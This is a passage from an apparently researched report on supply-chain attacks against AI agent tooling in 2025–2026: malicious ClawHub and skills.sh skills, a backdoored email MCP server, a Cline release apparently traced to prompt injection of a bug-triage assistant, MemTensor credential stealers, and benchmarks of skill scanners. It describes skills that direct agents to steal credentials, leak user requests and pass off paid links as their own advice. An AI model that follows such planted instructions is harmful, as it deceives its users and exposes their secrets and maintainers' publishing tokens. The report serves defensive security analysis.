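- A fourth, money-radar, gave financial advice to users in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent always to recommend products through links that paid the skill's publisher.
- The fifth, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

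The TradingView skills are the hardest to excuse. More than three months after Koi's report, somebody used the best-known trick on the site again, and one of the two skills received a "Pass". JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* had publicly exposed the Omnicogg skill in March, when it had more than 5,000 downloads. The marketplace didn't need a better scanner to remove it after that, but it was still available in mid-May.

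Money-radar and letssendit are harder for scanners to judge because they do not need malware. Money-radar's instructions openly told the agent to use the publisher's links, and many honest websites earn money that way. But the publisher misled the agent, and through it the user, who asked for advice and got a sales pitch presented as the agent's own recommendation. The skill also took its list of about 60 products from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations without releasing a new version for ClawHub to check.

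OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. These cases show that harmful skills were getting past the checks, but not how often the checks failed.

### The rules in late 2026

Anyone with a GitHub account "old enough to pass the upload gate" can still upload to ClawHub, though OpenClaw's *ClawHub* no longer gives the required age. The bigger change, described in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, is that every new release now stays out of search results and cannot be installed or downloaded until it passes automated checks. If the checks find malicious content, keep failing or run out of time, ClawHub does not publish the release. In February, VirusTotal's scan ran separately after publication, and OpenClaw's later guidance said only that new releases "may" be held back.

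OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains the labels that users see. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, though OpenClaw warns that this is not a guarantee. "Review" and "Warn" call for increasing caution, and "Malicious" means users should not install the skill. A separate risk level describes how much power a skill has when it works as intended, so a legitimate skill that posts to someone's social media account can be medium risk. The audit combines the scanners ClawScan, Tencent's A.I.G. and SkillSpector. VirusTotal is no longer listed as part of it.

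The marketplace now has rules against most of what the attackers did in January. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids flooding the site with near-identical listings, inflating download counts, hiding what an installation involves and pretending to be another publisher. Publishers can't label their skills "official", "trusted" or "verified". OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for abusive publishers, which can lead to an automatic warning and then a ban.

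These rules would probably have stopped hightower6eu quite early, because one account publishing hundreds of copies of the same skill is easy to spot. Holding each release until it passes is also an improvement. The rules would do less against a patient attacker who publishes a single useful skill, or against a skill like money-radar, which gets its content from elsewhere after installation. The account requirement also does little to establish who a publisher is, which is why some marketplaces verify publishers separately.

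### How common malicious skills are

The alarming percentages in news about agent skills often combine malicious skills with merely careless ones. Two academic studies make it possible to separate them, but neither covers ClawHub. Both used skills collected from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills found in public GitHub repositories without vetting them.

*Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu and colleagues, used an automated scanner on 31,132 skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), took a stricter approach. It narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 by searching their text and code for suspicious patterns. The team ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 by hand, counting a skill as malicious only if it behaved harmfully and showed signs that its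 author intended the harm.

| Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,857 on ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills | 341 | 11.9% |
| More than 10,700 on ClawHub, by 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills, including the first 341 | 824 | At most 7.7% |
| 31,132 from two other sites, December 2025 | At least one vulnerability | 8,126 | 26.1% |
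| The same 31,132 | At least one high-severity pattern | About 1,600 | 5.2% |
| 98,380 from the same two sites, January 2026 | Confirmed malicious skills | 157 | 0.16% |

The 26.1 per cent figure covers skills built in risky ways, such as those that ask for more access than they need or install other software without specifying an exact version. It also includes legitimate security-testing tools, which do suspicious things on purpose. When the researchers checked the scanner against skills they had labelled by hand, 86.7 per cent of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5 per cent of all the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, the errors would nearly cancel out and the true share would be about 27 per cent.

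Most of the 5.2 per cent of skills with high-severity patterns were probably not malicious. The first study says that these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but the second study searched the same two sites a month later and could confirm only 0.16 per cent of skills, about one in 630, as malicious. The scanner assigned severity by the type of pattern alone, which does not show the author's purpose.

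However, the true share of malicious skills on those sites is likely to be higher than 0.16 per cent. The second study never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and it stopped each test after 60 seconds, so a skill that acted later or only in response to an unusual request could have gone undetected. The first study left out more than 7,000 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and malicious skills may have been more common among them. Even so, a true share of 5.2 per cent would be more than 30 times the confirmed share.

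ClawHub's rate of malicious skills, 11.9 per cent, was much higher than the 0.16 per cent on the other two sites, mainly because Koi took its snapshot just after the ClawHavoc campaign had uploaded 335 of them. Openness alone doesn't explain the difference, since the other two sites did not vet skills either. Without the ClawHavoc skills, six of the remaining 2,522 were malicious, or 0.24 per cent. This is close to the rate on the other sites, although six is a small number and Koi used a different method. One group was also responsible for 54.1 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills on those sites, mostly by imitating well-known brands.

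One publisher can therefore change these percentages within a day, and a marketplace can reverse the change by deleting a few accounts. The percentages also don't measure a particular user's chance of installing something malicious, because users don't choose skills at random. O'Reilly's test skill, for example, was one listing among hundreds but ranked at the top.

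## Trusted agent extensions that turned malicious: Postmark, Cline and MemTensor

Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub were new, so the attackers had to persuade people to install them. Between September 2025 and September 2026, harmful releases also appeared in three agent tools that people were already using. In the first case, the publisher of an email connector changed it himself. In the other two, outsiders got the credentials that the coding agent Cline and the memory software company MemTensor used to publish their packages. There is no public evidence that anyone deceived a human maintainer in any of the three cases.

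### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a commercial email-sending service. Its owner maintains an MCP server on GitHub that lets an AI assistant send messages, use templates and track campaigns. In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak copied the server's code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi, the security firm that exposed the package, describes him as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

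The early versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of each message to the developer's address. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

The extra line needed no new permission, because users had installed the server to send email for them. The agent's messages still arrived, so it had no reason to report a problem. Even a user who approved every email would have seen only the recipients the agent had chosen, because the server added the hidden one afterwards. Koi warned that password resets, invoices and confidential documents could have leaked. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* makes clear that the theft was limited to messages sent through the server, so it didn't expose the rest of a user's inbox.

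The publisher deceived the people who installed the package. Its name matched the official project's and nearly all its code came from that project, so they could easily have taken it for Postmark's own. He didn't need to deceive a maintainer because he maintained the npm package himself and had full authority to release it. Someone else could in principle have taken over his account, but the copied emails went to a domain that Koi thought was another of his side projects.

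ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that phanpak first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. Users therefore had at most two days with the 15 clean versions. That is little time to form the daily routine described by Koi, which presents the attack as a betrayal by a tool that had worked flawlessly for 15 versions.

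Koi wondered whether the developer had run into money trouble or received a tempting offer. The theft came only two days after the first upload, so it seems more likely that he had planned it from the start. But he used his real name and what looked like his own domain, which would have been very careless for a planned theft. He didn't reply when Koi contacted him, and he deleted the package.

### A Cline release that installed OpenClaw

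Cline is an AI coding agent that developers run from the command line or inside a code editor. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line edition. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) found that the agent program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, and that the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw when someone installed the package.

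Anyone who compared the two programs would therefore have found no difference, just as investigators found the source code of the malicious Axios release unchanged. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains editors.

Cline stressed that the release delivered no malicious code, which is accurate because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. But according to OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, nobody at Cline had authorised or intended the installation. Users hadn't asked for it either, and some companies had banned OpenClaw.

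The attacker could have used the same script to install something much worse, such as a password stealer like the one in the ClawHavoc skills. Socket, in a comment reproduced by longform.social, pointed out that whoever published the release "had the ability to install anything".

### How the Cline token was lost

Cline used a language model to help sort its public bug reports, which almost anyone could submit. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that outsiders could mislead the model. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes the weakness as a prompt injection in the project's automated handling of reports.

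Cline's statements prove that an intruder held a working publishing token, and Khan's research shows that the sorting assistant had a serious weakness. Saoud Rizwan's post-mortem traces the incident to a vulnerability, and SafeDep describes an attack that began with prompt injection and ended with the unauthorised release. Prompt injection is therefore the best explanation of how the token was lost.

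This doesn't establish who took the token. Cline's advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, refers only to "an unauthorized party". Khan, who had found the weakness and shown that such an attack was possible, added a clarification to his research after the release. "I did NOT conduct overt testing on Cline's repository," he wrote, according to Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*.

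The advisory mentions no fake company, video call or pressure on a maintainer. If the prompt injection explanation is right, the attacker manipulated the maintainers' AI assistant, and no maintainer had to approve anything. By contrast, Lasse Collin chose to trust Jia Tan, and Jason Saayman chose to install a supposed update. Cline's mistake was to run a program that read messages from strangers without isolating it well enough from the project's publishing credentials, so one of those messages could expose them.

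### A maintainer's assistant as a target

The underlying mistake is older than AI assistants. Several compromises in Valsorda's survey began with build services that acted on a stranger's pull request or comment. When no language model is involved, programmers can often fix the flaw by making the build job treat the stranger's text only as data, but this is much harder to guarantee with a language model.

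An assistant is also easier to approach than a maintainer, because it reads a report from a new account as readily as one from an old colleague. A person who gets a strange request may remember it and warn others, as several maintainers did after the Axios attack, but an assistant that handles each report separately won't detect a pattern across them unless somebody has built a system to look for one.

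Maintainers still have good reasons to use these assistants. Sorting every report by hand again would protect the publishing token, but many maintainers don't have time to do that.

It would be better to restrict what the assistant can access. A human volunteer who sorts bug reports usually needs permission to label and close them, but not the project's publishing credentials. If a stranger tricks an assistant with the same limited permissions, the worst result should be some mislabelled reports. More resistant models would help too, but Li and colleagues found that models respond differently to identical attacks, so relying on the model alone is risky.

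Other projects have had the same problem. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) began with a prompt injection in the assistant that labels reports for OpenAI's coding agent and worked towards the agent's npm package. The agent in AISI's July test also tried prompt injection, planting instructions for three coding agents in a bug report on myNetwork.

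After the unauthorised release, Cline revoked the token. Miggo, a security company, reports that Cline now publishes to npm through GitHub's build service without a stored token. This makes it more important to control who can change the release process. MemTensor lost its tokens through its own release process.

### What the MemTensor packages took

MemTensor makes MemOS, an open-source memory system for AI agents. On 23 September 2026, Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that two MemTensor packages contained programs that stole developers' secrets. The packages were an OpenClaw plugin on npm and MemoryOS on PyPI.

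The plugin connects OpenClaw to MemTensor's memory service. It looks up relevant memories before the agent handles a request and saves new ones afterwards. StepSecurity explains in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) that the plugin therefore runs inside a process that handles whatever the user types and may also have access to the user's credentials.

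The malicious versions used both kinds of access. They launched a hidden program, sckit, when OpenClaw's gateway started and each time the plugin looked up a memory. During a lookup, they also passed sckit the text of the user's request. In the PyPI package, sckit started as soon as another program loaded MemoryOS.

Neither package needed an installation script. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, notes that blocking such scripts in npm therefore did not protect developers. Blocking them would, however, have stopped the Axios trojan and prevented Cline 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw.

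According to Socket, sckit looked for login credentials and keys for package registries, code-hosting sites and cloud services, including npm, PyPI, GitHub, GitLab and AWS. It also collected keys for services such as Slack and the payment company Stripe, and sent what it found to an outside server. The evidence about users' requests is slightly less complete, but StepSecurity established that sckit received them. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) treats this as a leak of sensitive data. Anyone who had typed a password or a client's details into OpenClaw should assume the attackers have them.

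sckit could also spread. It contained instructions for publishing infected packages with the tokens it stole, much as Shai-Hulud had done on npm, and it could do this on both npm and PyPI. But Aikido, the security company that Antipov credits with discovering the campaign, found no public projects that sckit had gone on to infect. As of 28 September, the confirmed damage was limited to MemTensor's two packages.

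### How the attacker got into MemTensor

SafeDep traced the stolen publishing tokens to MemTensor's own release process on GitHub. Outside the project's main branch, the attacker added code to that process that took the npm and PyPI tokens when it ran. This required permission to change the project's repositories, so the attacker already had that access before taking the tokens.

How the attacker got that earlier access is not public, and Antipov reported on 28 September that nobody had confirmed it. 林 reports that the changes came through a particular maintainer's GitHub account, but somebody could have deceived the maintainer, as in the Axios case, or used a token stolen in an earlier attack. The account's activity also cannot prove whether its owner made the changes.

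Social engineering is therefore possible but unproven. The people who installed the packages had little chance of spotting the attack, because they were getting an update to a genuine project from its usual source. Unlike the users of postmark-mcp, they hadn't mistaken it for something else.

The order of the npm releases is also unexplained. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin were malicious, but 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. 林 suggests that the attackers were testing and improving their program between releases. Alternatively, somebody at MemTensor or an automatic process may have been publishing clean versions during the attack. If a person did it deliberately, MemTensor noticed the problem earlier than the public reports suggest.

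### Exposure and discovery

| Release | Published | When it was withdrawn or replaced | Number of users | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 17 September 2025 | Publisher deleted the package about eight days later | 1,643 downloads of all versions | Koi |
| Cline 2.3.0 | 17 February 2026, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Cline released a clean version after just under eight hours | No count in Cline's advisory | Not named in Cline's advisory |
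| MemTensor's OpenClaw plugin, three versions | 23 September 2026 | Still available later that day, gone by 28 September | No published count | Aikido |
| MemoryOS 2.0.34 | 23 September 2026 | PyPI had quarantined the project by later that day | No published count | Aikido |

The download total for postmark-mcp comes from Paubox, an email security company. Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week is more widely repeated. The two figures are consistent if the package was on npm for only a little over a week, which would be further evidence that it had no long record of good service.

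Koi also estimated that the package was sending its publisher between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, though it called this a guess. It assumed that 20 per cent of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those 300 was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The estimate is probably too high, because one organisation can download a package many times and automated systems download packages too. The assumption about emails is also questionable, since the backdoor copied only those sent through this server.

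Even less evidence is available for the other two. 林 reports that MemOS has about 11,500 stars on GitHub, but a star is only a bookmark and doesn't show who installed the affected plugin. When the malicious versions were discovered, they were the newest on both registries, so anyone who installed either package without choosing a version could have received one.

The harm could also last longer than the times in the table. Deleting a package from a registry doesn't remove it from users' computers, so after phanpak deleted postmark-mcp, installed copies kept sending him users' emails. Cline likewise had to tell users of 2.3.0 to check for OpenClaw and remove it if they didn't want it, because updating Cline would not remove it.

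Security companies found both postmark-mcp and the MemTensor packages by examining new releases. None of the published accounts credits a user with the discovery. In the event-stream and xz attacks, people noticed an odd warning and a slow login, respectively, but here email and memory kept working normally, so users had no visible sign of a problem.

A malicious release can be detected days before the public is warned about it. Koi, which sells this kind of monitoring, wrote that its software caught the postmark-mcp backdoor as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it. Its public report came about eight days later, and the entry in a public malware database, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), is dated 26 September. Anyone who wasn't a Koi customer could have kept using the package for more than a week after that first alert.

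The MemTensor warning came much faster. 林 places the malicious releases between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September, and Socket published its report at 09:16, less than three and a half hours later. PyPI acted the same day, but npm was still offering all three malicious versions of the plugin when The Hacker News published its article, also on 23 September.

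## Copies of popular skills and the scanners that passed them, 2026

Users got the MemTensor packages from MemTensor itself, but an attacker who can't get into a project can copy it, publish the copy under a similar name and benefit from the original's reputation, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did on npm. In 2026 attackers did this on a much larger scale with agent skills, even though skill marketplaces had added automated scanners for malicious uploads.

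Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. AIR, a security firm, ran a harmless test in June and reported a real campaign in November. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reported another real campaign in August. The companies' descriptions of the attacks are more reliable than their estimates of how many people were affected.

### AIR's test skill, June 2026

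AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it as a pull request to a GitHub repository that collects skills and had about 36,000 stars. A maintainer merged it after a few days, so anyone who looked up the skill saw the repository's 36,000 stars, which people had given to the collection before the skill was in it. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

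Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's, the three built into the marketplace skills.sh, and one from NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector is now part of ClawHub's audit. The files they reviewed were harmless, but the skill also relied on material on a website that AIR controlled. AIR changed that material after many people had installed the skill. Agents that used the skill then sent AIR their users' email addresses, but no other data.

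AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed either claim, and AIR used the same report to promote a skill marketplace it was about to launch. It also said it could have taken full control of every agent. That is doubtful as a general claim, because the damage would have depended on what each agent could access.

The weakness itself is better supported. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, had got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Zahn writes in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that this usually took less than an hour. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that skills which fetch outside material are risky, because the material can change after vetting.

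Like anyone who reviewed flatmap-stream in September 2018, when it was still harmless, the maintainer who merged AIR's skill would have found nothing malicious even by reading every line. The most useful question would have been who controlled the outside website.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh, July 2026

On 2 July 2026 somebody using the GitHub name karli-paperclip copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a new organisation with a similar name. According to Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by 5 July skills.sh, which belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel, listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals.

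On 11 July the account added instructions that led agents to run a credential-stealing program. The copies were eighth on the marketplace's list of trending skills that day, with 46,600 installs across six skills. They stayed available until 2 August, when Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity reporting them.

The program looked for login keys, cloud credentials and the tokens developers use to publish on npm and PyPI. Zenity doesn't connect any later package attack to the campaign.

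By the time the copied skills were removed, the marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs of them. Zenity, which reported the total, warns that it adds up installs of several skills from the same repository, many of which refer to one another, so it doesn't represent 1.7 million people.

Some of the installs may not have been real. One copied skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the account copied it. Earlier in the year, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that only 755 of 62,219 skills on skills.sh, or 1.2 per cent, had more than 1,000 installs. An unknown copy would be unlikely to pass that mark in three days on its merits. Zenity doesn't accuse the attacker of inflating the count, and automatic installs could be another explanation.

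The same person also published two malicious packages on PyPI that month, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a package registry and a skill marketplace. Outside researchers spotted the first package in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills remained malicious for 22 days, and Zenity found them only while looking for examples for a conference talk.

PyPI had the advantage of researchers who routinely examine new packages and record malicious ones in a shared database. Their entries for these two packages are the best independent evidence that the campaign was real. Exposure continued after detection, and downloads of both packages were recorded until 26 July.

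Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty listings with reserved names, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Zenity suspects that someone was keeping the names for later attacks.

### TrojanPony, July to November 2026

On 26 November, AIR reported a campaign it named TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies did everything the originals did, but they also installed a Windows trojan called MopsStealer that could download a password stealer.

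AIR counted 487 affected GitHub repositories. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) breaks the total down:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks (copies made through GitHub) of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| A real developer's projects, hijacked | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

Most of the 487 skills counted are copies of a few originals, and the total does not measure the number of victims. The forks still did harm because they kept the malware available after the attacker's first account was gone.

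All 20 hijacked projects belonged to one developer, Akagi201, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). One of them had 3,300 stars. The attacker added the malware with a stolen GitHub token, so visitors saw a genuine developer's account and history. The reports don't explain how the attacker got the token.

Some of AIR's account has outside support. ThreatFox, a public malware database, first recorded the trojan in its entry *MopsStealer* on 18 October, more than a month before AIR's report. This confirms that the malware exists, but not that the campaign began in July. *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026), published on 7 December, gives a count seven times AIR's for what appears to be the same malware. The difference may be because Baskin's count covers fake software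 downloads generally. Baskin's employer, Socket, also sells security products.

When AIR published its report, one malicious copy of ponytail was still on skills.sh with a "Pass" from three audits. Zahn found it still there three days later, on 29 November, with passes from Gen, Snyk and Socket. Socket published Baskin's research on the malware eight days later.

### What a pass covers

A check covers only what was present when it ran. A pass for the Paperclip copies on 5 July would have been correct but out of date by 11 July. Even a new check of the files in AIR's skill would have found nothing, because the change was outside those files. Money-radar, the ClawHub skill, fetched its product recommendations from its publisher's website, so they could also change without any change to the skill's files.

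skills.sh makes this worse because, as Holzbauer and colleagues explain, it doesn't store the skills it lists. The installer downloads each skill from its author's GitHub repository, so the user gets whatever is there at the time. ClawHub distributes its own stored copies, so the files a user installs can be the ones its scanners checked. Pinning also protects against changed files, but neither approach covers a web page that the skill's instructions direct the agent to read.

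Regular rescans would have helped with the Paperclip copies. Daily scans could have found the harmful instructions at any point over about three weeks, provided the scanner could recognise them.

TrojanPony suggests it might not have. The harmful program came with the skill, so the three passes can be explained without a change after the check. None of the reports gives the audits' dates, so the audits may have run on an earlier, clean version. If they didn't, all three scanners missed a malicious skill. Three passes also provide less assurance than they seem to if the scanners tend to overlook the same things.

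### Names, stars and install counts

Users also relied on other signs, most of which attackers could easily get. A name is easy to imitate, and a word like "improved" gives people a reason to prefer the copy. People can also star a repository without reading its code. IT之家 reports that five of the TrojanPony repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, and that AIR suspects somebody inflated the number. ThreatRoundup adds that 50 bot accounts had forked the fake game.

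Install counts have a similar problem. Koi found nearly 3 million recorded downloads on two marketplaces for an earlier campaign that used malicious code editor extensions. It concluded that many were artificial, but thought a significant portion were real. False counts can attract genuine users, whose installs then make the total more believable.

A maintainer's reputation is different because other people have had a chance to test it. Jia Tan had to write patches, answer questions and put up with Lasse Collin's corrections for more than a year. The work proved nothing about Jia Tan's intentions, but it took a lot of effort, and each bad patch could have made someone suspicious. The person behind karli-paperclip had a trending skill nine days after copying the project.

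An attacker can still use a reputation that someone else earned. Akagi201's attacker stole one, and AIR used the reputation of a respected collection by getting its skill included. A reputation can also remain after the person who earned it has left. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names an outsider could have taken over. One of the skills had 2,032 installs. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and told the marketplaces.

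Agents do not necessarily choose more carefully than people. Island, another security company, reports that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found malicious repositories on their own when it asked them to look for new abilities. An agent could treat such a repository's description as genuine documentation and pass its installation instructions on to the user. The user would then be relying on an agent that had judged the repository by the same names and descriptions that mislead people.

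### How many malicious skills the scanners catch

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. It tested Cisco's and Sentry's scanners both with fixed rules alone and with a language model added.

The malicious skills came from three sources. The researchers collected 703 that attackers had published on ClawHub and took 27 from the scanners' own test files. A language model wrote the other 3,214 to cover kinds of attack that are rare in practice. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment and kept it only if they saw evidence of the intended attack. The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub.

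| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

The scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also raised many false alarms. They use language models to judge what a skill is meant to do, but legitimate skills also install helper programs, run commands and request access tokens. These steps are suspicious only when the skill's purpose doesn't justify them. Scanners that look for known signs of malware rarely raise such false alarms, but they miss skills that do harm through ordinary-looking instructions.

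Most of the scanners detected malicious code better than prompt injection. AI-Infra-Guard, which is part of ClawHub's current audit under the name A.I.G., caught 99.2 per cent of the skills with malicious code and 74.8 per cent of those with prompt injection. Sentry caught 97.6 per cent of the skills with prompt injection, according to the paper's detailed results, although the abstract suggests that even the best scanner did badly on them. SkillSpector was not tested.

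The ranking depends heavily on the choice of samples. On the 703 real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9 per cent instead of 21.6, and Snyk 77.2 per cent instead of 28.7. AI-Infra-Guard fell to 74.0 per cent. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of these skills, and most included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. VirusTotal recognised that malware very well, but caught only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly.

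Results on the real samples mostly measure how well a scanner recognises a few past campaigns, and results on the larger set depend on what one language model produced. Neither predicts how a scanner will do against next year's attacks. Some of the prompt injection samples may also be unusually easy to detect, because the researchers kept those that their test agent noticed and refused.

VirusTotal's count of four false alarms also looks too low. Guo and colleagues chose harmless skills that had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which included VirusTotal, so the sample was not a fair test of its false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal's reports on ClawHub flagged 36.2 per cent of the skills it had scanned. The benchmark may also have used a different VirusTotal service from the language-model review on ClawHub.

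Older security tools were not an adequate substitute. Attention Tracker, a defence against prompt injection, caught every malicious skill in the benchmark only because it flagged all 7,944 skills, including the harmless ones.

### Why most flagged skills would be harmless

A scanner's false alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. The share of flagged skills that are harmless is

H = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb]

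where b is the share of all skills that are malicious, r is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless skills it flags by mistake.

Guo and colleagues cite a count by Snyk, which sells a scanner, of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. If each was a separate skill, b is about 1.9 per cent. A marketplace with 10,000 skills would then have 190 malicious ones and 9,810 harmless ones. With Sentry's results from the benchmark, the scanner would:

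- catch 187 of the malicious skills and miss three
- flag 2,298 harmless skills by mistake

Of the 2,485 flagged skills, 92.5 per cent would be harmless, or about 12 for every malicious one. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take a person about 414 hours.

The real proportion could be better, because the harmless skills in the benchmark were popular ones, which may do more powerful things than average and so raise more alarms. It could also be worse, because Liu and colleagues could confirm only 0.16 per cent of the skills in their collection as malicious. At that rate, more than 99 per cent of the flagged skills would be harmless.

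A marketplace that blocked everything Sentry's scanner flagged would therefore lose nearly a quarter of its legitimate skills. If it only displayed warnings, users would learn to ignore them. Snyk's scanner would raise far fewer false alarms, about 201, but it would miss 135 of the 190 malicious skills. Sentry's scanner makes more sense as a first stage, if something cheaper than human review can sort through the skills it flags.

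### Disagreement between scanners, and a second look

Security scanners seldom flag the same skills, which makes it hard to use agreement among them to separate real threats from false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and found that flagging rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for Socket on skills.sh to 41.9 per cent for OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub. Those rates come from different collections of skills, but results also differed when five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

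The researchers then checked flagged skills against the projects that contained them, because a command that seems alarming on its own may be normal in, say, a project for managing servers. They sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged, and had a model compare each skill with its repository's documentation and code. They also considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52 per cent) remained suspicious.

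This is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, since even the skills that two scanners agreed on flagging mostly fitted their surroundings. It doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were harmless. Two people took a random sample of 20 flagged repositories, found that two had disappeared, and judged the other 18 benign. That result is consistent with a true malicious share of up to about 15 per cent because the sample is so small. The 0.52 per cent is a share of flagged cases, so it can't be compared directly with Liu and colleagues' 0.16 per cent of all skills.

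The extra check cost about a cent per skill, so it could serve as a second stage after a strict scanner. But attackers can fake a project's surroundings too, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge. The Paperclip copies came with the genuine project's documentation and nearly all its code, so they would probably have seemed to belong there. The copies' newness might have counted against them, but many legitimate skills are also in new repositories with few users, and 43.4 per cent of the repositories with flagged skills had no stars.

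## npm provenance and the malicious releases that carried valid records

A provenance record documents the source and build that a package came from, whereas scanners try to judge what a package or skill will do once installed. npm has supported provenance records since April 2023. Between May and September 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid provenance records from at least five projects on npm, including one of Red Hat's, even though such records seem well suited to countering attackers who add something to a release that isn't in the public source.

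### How a build gets a signed record

A maintainer who wants a record has to build the package on a supported build service, such as GitHub Actions, rather than on their own computer. The process also depends on Sigstore, a free public service that issues signing certificates and keeps a log of their use. GitHub (2023) outlined the process when it introduced the feature:

1. The build service gives the build job an identity token. This is a short signed statement of which repository the job is working on and which workflow (the file of instructions for the build) it is following.
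2. The job creates a temporary signing key and sends the token to Sigstore.
3. Sigstore checks that the token came from the build service and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the record, which contains the package's hash (a fingerprint of its contents), the repository, the exact version of the source code and the build instructions.
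5. Sigstore adds an entry to a public log that is designed so that nobody can quietly change it, and npm stores the record with the package.
6. A user's computer compares the hash in the record with the package it downloaded, then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.

Because the certificate expires quickly, maintainers don't have to guard a signing key for years. The log entry's timestamp shows that the certificate was still valid when the job used it. Maintainers can also search the log for records that someone else obtained in their project's name.

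On npm's website, a package with a provenance record has a green check mark. Clicking it shows links to the source code, the build file and the log entry, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. npm also checks then whether the linked source still exists, and displays an error if it doesn't (GitHub, 2023). Developers can check all their installed packages at once with an audit command. But npm's installer doesn't require a record, so the malicious Axios releases reached users without one.

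npm adds a second signed statement, described in npm's *Generating provenance statements*, which confirms that an authorised user published the package.

### Trusted publishing

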